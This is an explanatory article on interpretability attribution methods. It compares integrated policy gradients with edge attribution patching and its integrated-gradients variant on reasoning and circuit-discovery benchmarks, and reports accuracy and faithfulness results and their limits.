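When only the final answer is rewarded, every token in a solution has the same advantage. A routine "therefore" is weighted the same as the calculation that decided the result, and only averaging over many solutions can separate them. As a result, IPG identifies components that matter to the outcome, but not the step where a particular solution went wrong.

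### Which solutions to average over

Li and colleagues prove that the attributions add up to the difference in expected reward between the actual activations and the baseline. The proof requires generating new solutions from the altered network at every point on the path. Their formula for computing IPG uses only solutions from the unaltered network, which requires generating far fewer solutions, but the attributions are then no longer guaranteed to add up to that difference.

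In the single-token example, raising h from 0 to 2 raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.88, so h should get an attribution of 0.38. Sampling at every point between 0 and 2 gives this result. Sampling only at h = 2, and weighting by the reward minus its average, gives 0.21. The plain gradient times h gives exactly the same value, so integration does not improve the attribution here. In a real network, integration can still help because the logits are not a linear function of the activations.

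A post on the Alignment Forum, *circuit discovery through chain of thought using policy*, outlines a similar method that does sample from the altered network at every point, though its author had not implemented it. A commenter worried that small changes early in a long solution could have effects too erratic for gradients to capture. The author replied that the gradient estimate might be more erratic than the effects themselves, in which case generating many solutions with and without a component could give a less noisy measurement.

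### What the IPG experiments found

Li and colleagues applied IPG to features from sparse autoencoders and to single dimensions of the residual stream, which they call neurons. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each transformer layer reads and adds to. Most of their tests used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small model trained for mathematics.

Setting the top-ranked IPG features to zero cut the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 63.0% to 28.8%. Zeroing random features cut it only to 59.8%. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, the score fell from 12.1 to 10.8 with the IPG features zeroed and to 9.8 with random ones zeroed. The selected features therefore matter much more than random ones for mathematics, but not for general instruction-following.

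They also tried to improve the model by amplifying the selected neurons, often by only 10%, and compared IPG with ordinary integrated gradients and with random choice:

| Neurons amplified | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 63.0% | 10.0% | 24.8% |
| Random | 82.9% | 63.2% | 16.7% | 26.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 82.9% | 64.4% | 13.3% | 29.3% |
| IPG | 84.6% | 65.8% | 20.0% | 33.3% |

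GSM8K consists of school-level word problems and GPQA of graduate-level science questions. The AIME competition has only 30 problems, so IPG neurons' lead over random neurons there amounts to one problem. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were weaker. Amplifying IPG neurons raised its GPQA score from 23.2% to 27.3%, but amplifying random neurons raised it to 27.8%.

The GPQA gain in the table also seems to depend on the reward. When Li and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose to 26.8%, about the same as with random neurons. It reached 35.4% when a second language model graded the solutions. Li and colleagues suggest that these grades provide more information than marking answers right or wrong.

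One experiment checked IPG against direct intervention. Random groups of neurons were zeroed while the model wrote its solutions, and the groups whose removal lowered accuracy most were kept. The test was what share of these neurons each attribution method ranked in roughly its top 5%. On the Qwen model, whose solutions averaged about 550 tokens, the share was 0.305 for IPG, 0.091 for integrated gradients and 0.064 for neurons chosen at random. On a model whose solutions averaged about 4,000 tokens, it was 0.246 for IPG and 0.066 for integrated gradients, which did no better than chance.

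This reference is rough because it includes unimportant neurons that share a group with an important one. The overlap for IPG also varied considerably between random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.113. Even if we treat the reference as correct, IPG missed about 70% of the neurons in it.

The reference is also closer to IPG than to integrated gradients, because the reference and IPG both concern the correctness of the final answer and both compare the network with one where activations are zero. Li and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the log-probability of the answer tokens in solutions they held fixed. Its low overlap with the reference mainly shows that explaining the answer given the preceding text is a different task from explaining success.

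### Path points, baselines and running time

Li and colleagues isolated the effect of the path in IPG by running the method with a single policy gradient and with integration over ten points, keeping everything else the same. Amplifying the neurons chosen by the single gradient gave 64.6% on MATH-500 and 16.7% on AIME, while amplifying those chosen by integration gave 65.8% and 20.0%. The differences amount to six problems out of 500 and one out of 30. Integration also did better when they used autoencoder features, but such small margins don't support their conclusion that integration is critical to the method.

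The choice of baseline made little difference when the selected components were amplified. GSM8K accuracy was 84.6% with a zero baseline, 84.45% with mean activations and 84.0% with random noise. Weakening the components was a more sensitive test, as accuracy fell to between 10% and 22% with the zero and mean baselines but only to 78% with noise. A small gain from amplification is therefore poor evidence that a method has found the right components.

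With ten path points and five solutions per problem, attribution takes 50 gradient evaluations per problem, each covering all the tokens of a solution at once. The model first has to generate the five solutions token by token. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the attribution took two hours on one A40, a data-centre graphics card. Accuracy after amplification improved little when Li and colleagues used more than about 50 problems.

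The largest model tested was Qwen3-14B, where amplifying IPG neurons raised MATH-500 accuracy from 73.6% to 76.0%. Leading models are much larger and often write much longer solutions. Compute grows with both model size and solution length, and noise may too, since a single outcome has to be attributed across more tokens.

### Attribution patching

Most attribution research on language models concerns a single prediction, but it tests attributions against direct interventions more thoroughly. In *activation patching*, researchers run the model on two similar prompts. The clean prompt might be "Mary and John went shopping. John handed some milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, the second "John" becomes "Sally", so that "Mary" and "John" are about equally likely. The researchers then rerun the clean prompt with one component's activation copied from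 the corrupted run, and measure how much the prediction changes.

Patching components one at a time measures the effect of each patch exactly, but takes one forward pass per component. Patching the connections between components, called edges, takes many more passes. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 edges.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all of these effects together. For an edge from component u to component v, it calculates

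(z′_u − z_u) · ∂L/∂(input of v),

where z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts and L is a loss that measures the prediction. The gradient comes from the clean prompt. This is gradient × input with the corrupted prompt as the baseline, and it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole network.

Attribution patching's estimates can be poor. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), they explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and were on average about twice as large as those effects. Saturation can also make the estimate for an edge zero even when patching that edge has an effect.

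Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, proposed EAP-IG, which replaces EAP's single gradient with the average gradient over m points on the line between the two prompts. The line runs between the prompts' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their words inside the model, because words themselves have no halfway points. With m = 5, EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP.

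EAP-IG departs from strict integrated gradients by averaging each gradient along the path and then multiplying by the component's total change, whereas conductance multiplies at each step. For the hidden units in the earlier conductance example, h₁ = x and h₂ = x², EAP-IG gives 1/3 and 1/2. These sum to 5/6, although the output h₁h₂ rises by 1.

A slower variant interpolates the activations directly, one layer at a time. It needs m passes per layer, or 60 in total for a 12-layer network with m = 5.

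### Do five gradients find better circuits than one?

A circuit is a small set of edges that can do a task without the rest of the network. Researchers call a circuit faithful if the model still makes the same prediction when they give every edge outside the circuit the corrupted activation.

Hanna and colleagues found circuits in GPT-2 small for six simple tasks. The EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as the EAP circuits on every task, and clearly more faithful on four. EAP did worst on subject-verb agreement, where its circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. It had missed a crucial edge from the input to the first layer. But on the task with Mary and John, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while exact patching passed 0.8.

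Three path points were enough for good results. Averaging two gradients, one from each prompt, did as well as EAP-IG on five of the six tasks. Hanna and colleagues suggest that few points suffice because the two prompts are much more alike than a photograph and a black image. They also found that EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the patching effects than EAP's did, but did not consistently have less error. EAP-IG's advantage came from ranking the few most important edges correctly.

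The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*, extends the comparison to larger models. It defines the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m measures the preference for the correct answer, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every edge corrupted. The benchmark calculates f for circuits of many sizes. One score, the circuit-model distance, is the area between f and 1, so 0 is best. The other, the performance ratio, is the area under f, and higher is better.

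| Task and model | Distance, EAP | Distance, EAP-IG | Ratio, EAP | Ratio, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 1.85 |
| Names, Qwen-2.5 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 1.63 |
| Names, Gemma-2 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.29 | 3.20 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

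EAP-IG had the higher performance ratio in all 11 combinations of task and model in the benchmark. A ratio far above 1 means that the circuit favours the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, because it leaves out parts that work against that answer. Such a circuit is useful for finding components that help with a task, but it does not reproduce the model's behaviour. On distance, which measures how closely a circuit reproduces that behaviour, EAP-IG was better in four cases, equal in four and worse in three.

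The slower variant's additional passes were not worth running on most tasks. It had a higher performance ratio than EAP-IG in only one of the 11 cases, and on the hard science questions its distance was 0.37, twice that of EAP. It did best on a small network that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, where it scored 0.81 at identifying the correct edges, against 0.73 for EAP and 0.71 for EAP-IG. Exact patching scored only 0.28 there. Exact patching took so long to run that the researchers used fewer examples, and like the other methods it scores each edge separately, so it can miss the effect of removing several together.

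### Whether more steps help

Later gains on the benchmark came mostly from combining or filtering the scores better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which one team averaged the scores of EAP, both EAP-IG variants and a method that learns which edges to remove. This raised the performance ratio for GPT-2 on the names task from 1.85 to 2.43. Another team kept only edges whose scores had the same sign across resampled data, and matched or slightly improved on the distance of EAP-IG in most of the cases it entered. Its distance was worse on multiple choice with Llama-3.1, at 0.45 against 0.14 for EAP-IG.

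Studies from 2026 differ on how much the additional gradients help. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that attribution patching on fully trained networks was anti-correlated with the measured patching effects, and used integrated gradients to fix this. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) compares the similarity of attributions in a language model using different numbers of steps. The measured difference was 0.06 with one step, indistinguishable from zero, and only 0.10 with three, but 0.31 with four and 0.26 with seven. Three steps were enough for GPT-2, but would have hidden most of the effect here.

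In other cases, using more steps helped only a little. *When Attribution Patching Lies* measures the share of the five most important attention heads that each method recovers on a year-comparison task. For GPT-2, plain attribution patching recovered 70.1%, integrated gradients with ten steps recovered 73.0%, and a correction that uses second derivatives at several points recovered 83.2%. For another small model, Pythia-410M, ten steps raised the share from 76.0% to 80.0%.

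Integrated gradients can also do worse than a single gradient. *FlyHack* (2026) tests both on a model of the fly's visual system, in which researchers had measured the effect of removing each connection. When average activations were used as the replacement values, integrated gradients with 20 steps ranked 127 important connections too low to be noticed, compared with 72 for edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses a single gradient. The scores predicted effect sizes only if the baseline matched the replacement values used in the intervention.

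The most efficient improvement is the midpoint rule, which *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) applies to EAP-IG. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, recommends EAP-IG as its default and offers a variant that uses a different path and takes about twice as long.

Five evaluations per pair of prompts take little compute. When Hanna and colleagues moved to models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the slowest step was testing whether the circuits were faithful. A stronger reason for caution is that, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, researchers developed these methods mainly on sets of similar prompts. They have only recently extended EAP-IG to individual prompts. A circuit that is faithful on average over 1,000 sentences about Mary and John may not explain the model's answer to any particular one.
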